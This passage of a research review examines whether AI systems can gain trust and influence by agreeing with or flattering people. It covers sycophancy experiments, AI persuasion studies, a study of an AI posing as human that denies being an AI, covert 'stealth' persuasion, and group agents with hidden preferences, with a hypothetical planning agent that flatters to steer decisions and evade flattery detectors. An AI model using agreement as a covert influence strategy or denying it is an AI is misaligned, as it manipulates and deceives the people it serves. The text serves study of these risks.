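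That computer praised people without taking a view on what they thought. A language model can endorse a particular opinion or action, and several of the researchers behind the ELEPHANT test have measured how this affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or took the readers' side. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

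The table gives the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trusts the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
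| Trusts the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Endorsement therefore raised trust by about half a point. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest, although it was only repeating their own view. They also said they were more willing to come back. Return visits would give an AI system with an aim more chances to pursue it, but the researchers did not track whether participants returned.

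The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, so the endorsing chatbot may have gained trust, or the critical one may have lost it by telling people they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to write because readers often took them as mild approval. Instead of praising both halls, the planning agent could have pointed out that the treasurer's plan conflicted with the organiser's. This would probably lose less trust than taking the other side in a quarrel, as the critical chatbot did.

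### When praise spoils agreement

Agreement may earn more trust when it comes without compliments. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people each discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots, typically for about six minutes. Two of the chatbots adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot of each kind also complimented the participant. Participants then rated how authentic their chatbot had seemed on a seven-point scale.

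| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without compliments | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Many participants found the chatbot insincere when it both praised them and agreed with them, and one compared it to a "yes man". When the chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, people could believe they had convinced it. One man in this group wrote that he did not think the bot was agreeing because of its programming, since he had been making good points.

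Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model would predict something like this, because people can more easily suspect a motive when praise and agreement come together. One result from Cheng and colleagues fits this prediction. They varied whether replies sounded warm and human or plain and machine-like, and endorsement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply sounded warm.

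Sun and Wang's result is fragile, though. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating how complimentary the chatbots were at 4.97 for the flattering ones and 4.81 for the neutral ones. Such a small difference seems unlikely to reverse the effect of agreement, and the statistical evidence for the reversal is only moderate. Sun and Wang also infer the effect on trust from a statistical model in which authenticity leads to trust, so the reversal is clearer for authenticity than for trust.

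If the result holds up, the planning agent would do better to call the small hall sensible and say nothing more. An agent that did this would also be harder to detect, because a test for flattering language would miss it.

### Trust and influence can come apart

People did not always follow the adviser they trusted more. In several of these experiments, either trust changed without a change in influence, or the less trusted adviser had at least as much influence as the more trusted one.

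In the second experiment in the first table, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from a person trusted its source more, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 points for integrity. The difference in integrity is larger than the one endorsement produced. But the label did not significantly change how much the reply affected participants' view of the dispute or their willingness to make amends.

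In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue either for the theory or against it. People found the AI more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and came away trusting AI more. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, but the one that argued against the theory produced more of the large changes, even though people liked it less.

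In both cases people could judge the arguments in front of them for themselves, so these results don't show that trust is useless. Trust should matter more when people cannot check what an adviser says, as when the planning agent assures a busy treasurer that one ticketing company is more reliable than another.

Many of these studies also measure influence on the same matter that the AI agreed about. People whose side the chatbot took in a quarrel felt more certain that they were right, as we would expect if agreement entrenches people's views. Steve Rathje and colleagues make a similar claim about politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). But in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI instructed to strengthen people's political views showed no sign of doing so, although conversations with an AI could make people less confident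 of those views for up to 21 days. Perhaps people already know the arguments for their views and are less likely to have heard the arguments against them.

Sun and Wang's results fall between the two. On average, their participants' opinions of driverless cars did not change. Among people who had a clear opinion beforehand, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 57% after the neutral chatbot that presented both sides.

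None of this shows whether the treasurer, pleased about the hall, will take the agent's advice on ticketing. Testing that requires a request about a different subject.

### A week of friendly conversation, then a request

Criminals already use this sequence. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online over weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them. They sent frequent messages and practised opinion conformity by mirroring the target's interests and values. A senior colleague then took over to get the money.

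The scams show that people can lose large sums to someone who has spent weeks earning their trust, but we can't tell from them how often the method works, because the operators drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the befriending, using volunteers from a university community and its networks. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, offering emotional support and steady attention, but the conversations stayed platonic.

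The agent was designed to pass for a person. It split its messages into short bursts, added small typing errors, waited before answering and "went offline" at night. If a participant fell silent, it could send a friendly message to restart the conversation. When participants asked whether it was an AI, it denied being one.

On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. In a survey at the end of the week, participants also reported trusting the AI more, with the clearest difference in emotional trust. They had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant called it "a very good listener" and felt understood.

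Only 22 people completed the study, so the result is suggestive at best. These percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Every participant received both requests, so a suitable test looks only at those who accepted one and refused the other. If all four who accepted the human's request also accepted the AI's, six people accepted only one, and all six chose the AI's. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If only three of the four accepted both, the split was seven to one, and the figure rises to 7%. If none did, the split was ten to four, and the figure is 18%.

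The two requests also differed in their pretexts and in the app they recommended. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners also had to fit the conversations into their working day, while the AI could give each participant more attention.

Even a larger study of this kind would leave the main question open, because the AI and the human partners were all friendly, and the AI was just better at building rapport. Some people will install a harmless app for anyone who asks nicely. To learn what the rapport contributed, the researchers would have needed a third partner that chatted politely for a week without offering support or agreement, and then made the same request.

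The study still comes closer than the others to the planning agent's strategy, because people acted on a request that had nothing to do with what the AI had been supportive about. But an app is easy to install and remove, so the study is weaker evidence about decisions that involve money. It also shows that friendliness helps conceal a scam. Three commercial content filters identified none of 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues as scams, because the messages were harmless when read one by one.

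### What changes opinions in a single conversation

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, rapport was less effective than information, though it had little time to develop. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports this work, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to persuade the participant of a given position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

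The researchers randomly varied the strategy that the model had to follow. When they told it only to be as persuasive as possible, it moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points. Several of the other strategies relied on the relationship with the listener or on the listener's own outlook:

- Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the person's views and listens before it argues, did significantly worse than the basic instruction.
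- Moral reframing, which ties the argument to the person's own values, also did significantly worse than the basic instruction.
- Storytelling, which uses personal experiences, did not match facts and evidence.
- Appeals to what similar people think did not match them either.

Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others also received details such as age and party. The models used this information to argue, but an agent that tries to gain influence by agreeing would also need to know what people think.

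Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive strategies led models to make the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though the strength of this relationship is uncertain because the estimate comes from only eight strategies. Models that make more claims also make more mistakes. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to use information.

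The design puts rapport at a disadvantage because each conversation has only about seven exchanges, and the model presents no evidence in the turns it uses to listen. The result implies that a campaigner with nine minutes should use them to present facts rather than build rapport. But it provides little evidence about an assistant that has already agreed with someone for months and needs only one sentence to recommend a ticketing company.

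Speed and volume also explain why AI systems now beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

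The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Short messages can be charming too, so the AI should have kept some of its lead if it had owed that lead to charm or tact. But the slowed AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and the experiment does not show how much of that performance came from its manner.

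These effects extend to actions. In the same series of experiments, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions (2026)* also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. A single conversation with an AI system can therefore influence what people do, even if the system hasn't spent a week building a friendship with them.

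### Affirmation inside an argument

These persuasive models may still have affirmed people, because models tend to do so even while arguing with them. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) studied posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. The researchers asked three models to reply to the same posts and used software to label the social signals in each reply.

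Nearly every reply from the models expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the study's title. Trust was the second rarest of the nine signals in the human comments that had won a delta. The models' odds of offering support were also about six and a half times as high as these commenters' odds.

Successful human comments conveyed knowledge or similarity (shared interests or outlook) more often than other human comments did. The odds were 84% higher for knowledge and 58% higher for similarity. The figure for similarity fits the idea that some agreement makes an argument more persuasive. It could also mean that people are more easily persuaded by those who already agree with them on most things, which is an assumption of bounded-confidence models. The AI models expressed both knowledge and similarity less often than the successful commenters did.

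Dönmez and Falenska then showed crowdworkers 100 pairs of replies, each made up of one by GPT-3.5 and a human one that had won a delta. In 83 pairs, most of the crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. They were guessing about someone else, however, and the human reply had actually changed the poster's mind. Their preference also stayed much the same whether the replies relied on the trust signal or the knowledge signal.

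The three models are several years old, and newer ones may affirm people less automatically. If they don't, the models in the AISI experiments probably affirmed people to some degree under every strategy. The experiments would then compare ways of arguing that all include some affirmation, and could not show what happens without it.

### Listening without agreeing

Deep canvassing has worked when humans do it, although it did poorly for AI. In 2016 the American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a field experiment in which canvassers talked to Miami residents at their doors for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked residents to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

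Kalla and Broockman later tested which part of the method mattered. In an experiment on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, published in 2020, some residents heard arguments alone. Others heard the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with a canvasser who listened without judging. The arguments alone had no effect, while the full conversation shifted attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who had the full conversation and one who had not, the first would be more favourable to unauthorised immigrants about 52% of the time.

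This is good evidence that how a persuader treats someone can matter even when the arguments stay the same. But the canvassers listened to residents' hostile opinions without endorsing or condemning them, whereas telling the treasurer that the small hall is a fine idea endorses the treasurer's opinion. If respectful listening is enough, an honest assistant could have the same effect without misstating its views.

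The AI version may have done worse for several reasons. A canvasser can tell a true story about a relative, while a model has to invent one or do without. People may also value a chatbot's attention less because it gives up nothing to listen, whereas a canvasser gives up an evening. Finally, the canvassers wanted to reduce prejudice, which may depend more on empathy, whereas the AISI experiments covered hundreds of policy questions on which facts could be decisive.

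### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a rare long experiment on AI persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. A third group also had the unmodified chatbot, but at the end had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

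The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This result is weaker evidence against a slow, concealed approach than it first seems. The hidden chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The open conversation raised the subject with everybody and stayed on it. This difference could explain why eight weeks of hidden persuasion had no advantage over one open attempt, even if arguments work better when nobody recognises them as persuasion.

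That difference matters outside experiments, where users can end the conversation. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* notes that the institute's own results depended on long, information-heavy conversations that people might not choose to have. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world.

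The experiment does not test an agreement strategy, because the hidden chatbot contradicted people from the start, although gently enough to escape notice. The researchers also did not vary how agreeable the chatbot was on other subjects, so the result cannot show whether agreement about a recipe or a cover letter would have made its political arguments more effective.

The third group comes closer, since its members used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks before it tried to persuade them. Some of the 21 points may reflect trust earned during those weeks. To find out, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that had the same open conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. If that group had moved just as far, the eight weeks of prior use would have had no added effect.

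An AI that gains influence by agreeing also avoids part of the problem the hidden chatbot faced. It can build trust by agreeing with users about whatever they happen to discuss, and the important subject needs to come up only once. The planning agent, for example, could wait for the group to ask which ticketing company to choose.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how much an AI agreed with people early on and then measured how much it influenced them on an unrelated matter. A study that did this could take most of its design from them.

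Participants would use an assistant for a week or more on ordinary tasks that involve some judgement, such as planning an event. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three versions. One would endorse the participant's opinions, another would help without commenting on them, and the third would disagree politely when it had a reason to. All three would have to be equally quick, accurate and available, because people also trust an assistant that does its job well. Given Sun and Wang's results, the researchers should either leave out compliments or vary them separately from agreement.

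After that, every version would give the same advice on a subject that had not come up before. The wording would have to be identical, because an assistant that had learned more about a participant might otherwise argue better. Participants should risk something real when they decide whether to follow the advice, such as part of their payment. The researchers would measure trust before giving the advice, since people who have just followed someone's advice may talk themselves into trusting that person.

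Advice about a number would allow a finer measurement than a choice between yes and no. Psychologists who study advice often use a quantity called the weight of advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a member of the planning group first expects 120 people at the conference, the agent says 200, and the member settles on 144. The member has moved 24 of the 80 places towards the advice, so w is 0.3. This is the same quantity as μ in the bounded-confidence model, the share of the gap that a person closes. The researchers could also test whether early agreement raises ε, the largest gap that people tolerate, by giving some people advice close to their own estimate and others advice far from it.

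The theories predict different changes in w. If agreement works by making people like the assistant, w should rise on every subject. If agreement entrenches people in their views, w should fall on the subject the assistant agreed about, whatever happens on other subjects. Reciprocity would raise w only briefly, so some participants should get the advice the next day and others a month later.

Two further comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. Some participants should get the advice from a chatbot they have never used. If, after a week with an agreeable assistant, they follow it as readily as participants advised by that assistant, the week has made them more trusting of AI in general rather than of one assistant. Some of the advice should also be bad. Trust in an assistant helps people when its advice is good, but if early agreement makes them equally willing to accept bad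 advice, it has made them easier to mislead.

The study would need many more people than Gressel and colleagues had. Suppose half the participants would follow a piece of advice anyway, and a week of agreement raises this to 56%, as in the invented example about liking and willingness. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual threshold for significance, the researchers would need about 1,080 people in each group, or about 3,240 for the three versions. Velez and colleagues ran a study almost that large for eight weeks.

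## What changes when several people or agents share the conversation?

In a group, an AI agent can influence people who never speak to it. They see whom it supports, notice how many others share its view, and react to one another as well as to the agent. In experiments, several agents that share an opinion pressure people to go along with it, and a companion who resists a persuader makes the persuader less effective. It is less clear whether a friendly companion who gives in makes a persuader more effective than it would be alone. There is little evidence yet on assistants that serve people who disagree with each other, but one study suggests these assistants side with whoever has the stronger preference.

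### One person against a majority

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others in the room were working for Asch, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that participants followed the majority in about a third of those rounds, and that about three-quarters did so at least once. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

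A majority of three had nearly as much effect as a larger one. When one other person gave the right answer, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often. They felt warmly towards this partner but denied that the partner was the reason they had stood firm.

Asch also tried a partner who gave right answers at first and then joined the majority. After the partner switched, participants gave in about as often as people who had faced a united majority from the start.

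Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries found that conformity had fallen in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries with more collectivist cultures.

People may follow a majority because they want to fit in, which psychologists call normative influence, or because they take the others' answers as evidence, which is called informational influence. In a second meta-analysis, published in 2005, Bond argued that normative influence should matter more when people answer in front of the majority, and informational influence more when they answer privately. The data partly supported this. Someone who only wants to fit in may change their answer to match the majority's but privately keep their own view.

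Before language models, machines did not reliably make people conform. According to the review in Sasaki and Inaba (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, one version of Asch's experiment using robots found no significant conformity, but another found that people did conform. A third study found that children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

### A friendly companion who gives way

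Sasaki and Inaba tested whether people follow an AI "peer" that lets itself be persuaded. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. In all four, an AI persuader spent five turns urging the participant to eat regular or balanced meals. In three, a second AI agent called Yuu listened and replied to the persuader alongside the participant.

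Yuu began by doubting the persuader's case in all three conditions. In one, it accepted the case in the third turn of the persuasion. In the other two, Yuu first chatted with the participant for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning. It talked about itself, asked questions and showed empathy, while the persuader stayed out of the conversation. After this chat, Yuu accepted the persuader's case in the third turn in one condition and remained doubtful to the end in the other.

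The researchers asked participants about their eating habits beforehand and about the habits they would like to have afterwards, on five-point scales. The friendly Yuu who gave way produced 0.425 points more change than the Yuu who gave way without small talk, and 0.625 points more than the friendly Yuu who held out. Both differences were statistically significant. The persuader working alone also did significantly better than the persuader whose friendly companion held out, by 0.358 points. Subtracting these figures from one another gives each condition's result relative to the lone persuader:

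| Yuu's behaviour | Attitude change compared with the lone persuader |
|---|---|
| Chats first, then gives way | +0.267 (not significant) |
| Gives way without chatting first | −0.158 (not significant) |
| Chats first, then holds out | −0.358 (significant) |

The experiment therefore shows that people respond to what a companion does, but it does not establish that a persuader gains by bringing a friendly accomplice. The clearest difference from the lone persuader was that a companion who held out helped people resist persuasion, much as Asch's partner helped people resist the majority. A friendly accomplice could still add about a quarter of a point, because an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

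The gain may have been small because the doubts that made Yuu's change of mind believable first made participants less receptive to the persuader. In the turn-by-turn ratings, participants accepted less of the persuader's case while Yuu was still voicing doubts than people who faced the persuader alone. Their acceptance then jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave way. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and before it they had practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded. Some may have worked out what the researchers expected.

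The advantage of small talk over no small talk is the result closest to an agreement strategy. Yuu built rapport on one subject and then influenced people on another. Small talk did not make Yuu seem more persuasive, so people may not have noticed its effect. But the study compared a friendly chat with no chat, so it cannot separate the effect of friendliness from that of familiarity. Yuu's later messages also differed. After small talk, they more often mentioned getting excited about the change, while without it they more often mentioned feeling at ease. That enthusiasm might have made Yuu more persuasive even without rapport.

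### Several agents with the same opinion

An operator could also put several agents in the chat and have them all say the same thing. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. All participants heard the same arguments, whether one agent made them all or several took turns.

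When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that facing five agents felt like an attempt to take away people's freedom to choose, and that some people resisted.

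When the agents agreed with participants, people's views became more extreme. They moved away from the neutral midpoint by an average of 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was significant, so these results don't show that views become steadily more extreme as more agents agree. They do suggest a risk for an operator who surrounds someone with supporters, because the person may become harder to persuade on that subject.

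Participants felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one, but did not find a larger group of agents more informative. They may have assumed that all the agents drew on the same knowledge. One person compared the five agents to a high school clique. Part of this pressure came from a host agent, which sometimes announced that all the others agreed. The study had about 30 people in each group, so it remains very uncertain where pressure turns into resistance.

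This design could test an agreement strategy by also comparing people who first heard the agents agree with them about video games with people who first heard the agents disagree. If the first group then moved further toward the agents' view on self-driving cars, the early agreement would have given the agents some influence.

### Supporters who change sides

Lee and Lee studied agents whose positions could change. Each of their 127 participants discussed two statements with three AI agents, over four rounds per statement. One statement was factual, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other was a matter of preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants recorded their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the first round and after every round. The researchers assigned them to one of three groups:

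- Majority: all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- Minority: one agent opposed the participant and two supported them throughout.
- Spreading dissent: one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in the third round and the last in the fourth.

The three groups hardly differed on matters of preference. Opinions on factual statements moved furthest among participants whom all three agents opposed. About 24% of these participants moved steadily towards the agents, 17% moved steadily away from them, and the rest took a mixed path. The share who changed sides at least once was 46% with a united majority, 37% with spreading dissent and 26% with a lone dissenter, but these differences were not statistically significant.

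In the third group, two agents took the participant's side and later argued against it, as an agent with an agreement strategy might. On factual statements, this changed opinions less than opposing people from the start, even after the last round, when all three agents opposed the participant in both groups. Early support gave the agents no visible advantage. However, the comparison favours the agents that opposed people throughout, because they had four rounds to argue, while the agents that switched sides had one or two. The agents also supported and then opposed people on the same statement, so the experiment does not test whether supporting people on one subject would help to persuade them on another.

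One participant felt they "must have missed something" when the other agents switched to the dissenter's side. Another was confused by the sudden change and went along without being convinced. An agent that changes sides probably needs to give a reason, especially if people can scroll up and read what it said before.

In the minority group, two agents supported the participant and one dissented. Their average ratings for trust and usefulness were higher than those of agents who all opposed the participant. When the researchers looked at the agents separately, the dissenter scored slightly lower than the supporters, but the difference was not significant. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also reports that some participants, with a dissenter for comparison, dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more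 independent.

### Going along or changing one's mind

Lee and Lee tried to separate outward compliance from conversion, a real change of view, by asking participants about both. Participants were much more inclined to say that their belief had changed than that they had answered against their true belief. Neither rating differed significantly between the three groups, even though opinions had moved further under a united majority. People may not know why they changed their answers, or may not like to admit they gave in.

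Researchers could test this better through behaviour, by comparing what people say in front of the agents with what they answer privately, and then asking again some weeks later. A view that someone voiced only to fit in should disappear once the agents have gone. Both Song and colleagues and Sasaki and Inaba collected final opinions in a survey after the conversation, which makes mere politeness a less likely explanation. But the surveys followed almost immediately, so they cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

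Compliance might be enough for the planning group. It could sign with the ticketing company even if the two members who dropped their objection were not convinced. If the contract could be cancelled after a month, however, their unspoken doubts might resurface.

### A voice agent on a video call

Most of these experiments put one person among several agents. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which two people shared one agent. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners spoke by video with a voice agent called Lisa. The pairs advised an imaginary school on its signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. In each task, one person was assigned a strong preference and the other a flexible one. Lisa subtly promoted a preference of its own, which the participants had not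 been told about.

Each pair used three versions of the call. In the first, Lisa sat at the table and could speak at any time. In the second, it waited at the edge until someone invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the shared call, but each partner could consult it in a private room.

In the shared call, Lisa tended to support the partner with the stronger preference, because that partner's views dominated the conversation. This could have given that partner more influence, but the pairs often corrected for it. One participant noticed that Lisa was "picking my side", worried that the other person's ideas were being crowded out, and began to support them explicitly. Pairs also questioned Lisa's suggestions together and pointed out when it was only rephrasing what one of them had said.

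Visibility did not always make people more critical. Some were more polite to Lisa than they would have been alone, because their partner was watching. Pairs who already agreed sometimes asked Lisa for confirmation, which gave it another chance to promote its own preference.

Private rooms made the partners more competitive. In one pair, each partner asked Lisa to help defeat the other's argument. People also brought back only the advice that suited them, and sometimes presented Lisa as endorsing their position when it had not clearly done so.

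Lisa's influence was harder to notice there because it came with approval. One participant asked about cooking as a way to bring students together. Lisa called it a great idea, then suggested tracing each ingredient's journey around the world, which served its hidden aim of teaching students to see humanity as one connected system. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences before they consulted Lisa separately. They came back talking about trade, and the rest of their discussion continued from there.

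These examples show affirmation and steering in the same reply, but they don't show that the affirmation made the steering work. Lisa's suggestion about ingredients may have worked simply because it was interesting. To test this, Johnson and colleagues would have needed a version of Lisa that made the same suggestions without the praise. Participants gave similar ratings for all three versions of the call when asked how much Lisa had influenced their final decision.

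### Whose side does a shared assistant take?

Developers have mostly built language models to please one person at a time. Chat software usually labels all human input as coming from a single "user", as *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) explains. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, add that preference training usually reduces people's wishes to one score. They describe the task of serving several people as choosing the action a that maximises

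w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves person i and wᵢ is the priority that person should have. The assistant must also keep to rules about who has authority and who may see which information.

Suppose an assistant seeks approval under this formula, and the treasurer and the organiser each give a reply 1 point if it endorses their hall, 0 if it endorses the other hall, and 0.6 if it vaguely praises both. In private chats, the assistant can endorse each person's hall and earn 2 points in total. In the shared chat, both people read the same message. If they count equally, endorsing one hall earns 1 point and the vague reply earns 1.2, so the assistant gives the vague reply. If the organiser counts twice as much, endorsing the organiser's hall earns 2 points and the vague reply earns 1.8, so the assistant endorses that hall.

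Plainly stating that the two plans conflict may be the most useful reply, but it loses in both cases if each person scores it only 0.4. Making messages visible to everyone therefore stops the assistant from endorsing both halls unnoticed, but does not by itself make it candid.

The weights should come from the group's own rules, such as one giving the treasurer the final say on money. Yang and colleagues warn that without such a rule, a model may favour the person who writes most assertively or whose account dominates the conversation. Lisa's support for the partner with the stronger preference fits this warning.

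Researchers tested 26 models with simulated users who gave conflicting instructions, asked for confidential information or tried to arrange a meeting. Models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. Some settled on a meeting too soon. Rules determined the right answer in these tests, so the results do not measure how often a model flatters each member of a group in turn.

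The closest evidence on how models treat several participants is the ELEPHANT study, in which models often told each person in a quarrel, in separate chats, that they weren't at fault. A follow-up could test whether models also do this when both people share the conversation. It would present the same quarrels first in one chat with both people, then in private chats that share a memory. If the model sided with both people only in private, it would be adapting to what each person can see.

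### Mediators in private and in the open

Mediators often talk to each side alone before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) compared an AI system with professional mediators at this stage. In their first study, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Each talked for eight to ten minutes with the AI or a human mediator.

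The AI affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, and the human mediators did so in 18.9% of theirs. Trust still rose by about the same amount, 0.67 points on a five-point scale with the AI and 0.64 with the human mediators. But students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as 0.20 points more important than before, on average, while those who had talked to the human mediators rated them as 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI's affirmation hardened people's positions.

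If all three roommates had been real and had prepared with the AI mediator, each might have arrived more confident in their own case. The mediator would then have earned everyone's trust while making an agreement harder to reach. But no joint session took place, and someone can care more about an issue and still be willing to trade it for something else.

In a second study with 22 students, the researchers told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. Affirmation fell to 16.8% of messages. Trust still rose, by 0.41 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, and no random assignment between the two studies, the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

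An AI mediator can also take part in a chat that both sides see. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller in a dispute with a dissatisfied customer over a basketball jersey. Each chat had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and proposed more trade-offs, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review. The study found only weak evidence that the AI helped the two sides reach deals that were better for both.

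The mediator was instructed to stay neutral and help the parties reach a voluntary agreement, so it could be useful without endorsing either side's story. The planning agent could do the same by asking whether sponsors would pay the extra cost of the large hall. But because the customer in this experiment was another AI system, the results cannot show whether two angry people would both regard the mediator as fair, or whether one would resent its attention to the other.

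The Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, is a more direct way to find common ground. Members of a group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how much each member will like each draft. In the experiments, participants preferred the resulting statements to those written by human mediators more often than not, and groups were less divided afterwards. This system is also designed to win everybody's approval, but it must do so with a single text that all of them can read and criticise.

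All of these studies gave people short tasks, and none followed a group that used an assistant for weeks to make its own decisions. Real colleagues have old quarrels, talk to one another outside the chat and can stop using an assistant they distrust. Businesses that already use assistants in their work chats could supply some of the missing evidence, if their staff consented. Researchers could look for disputes in which both sides consulted the assistant privately, compare what it told each side with what it wrote in the shared chat, and see whose proposal the group adopted.

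## Do AI agents influence one another by agreeing?

The five members of the planning group could each send an agent and let the agents choose the hall and the ticketing company together. Researchers have barely tested whether one of those agents could influence the others by agreeing with them first. In one experiment, a short friendly chat made language models easier for another model to persuade on an unrelated subject. Most other studies of groups of models show agents giving way to a majority or to a persistent advocate, a weakness that an agent with a goal could exploit without agreeing with anyone.

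### Small talk before an argument

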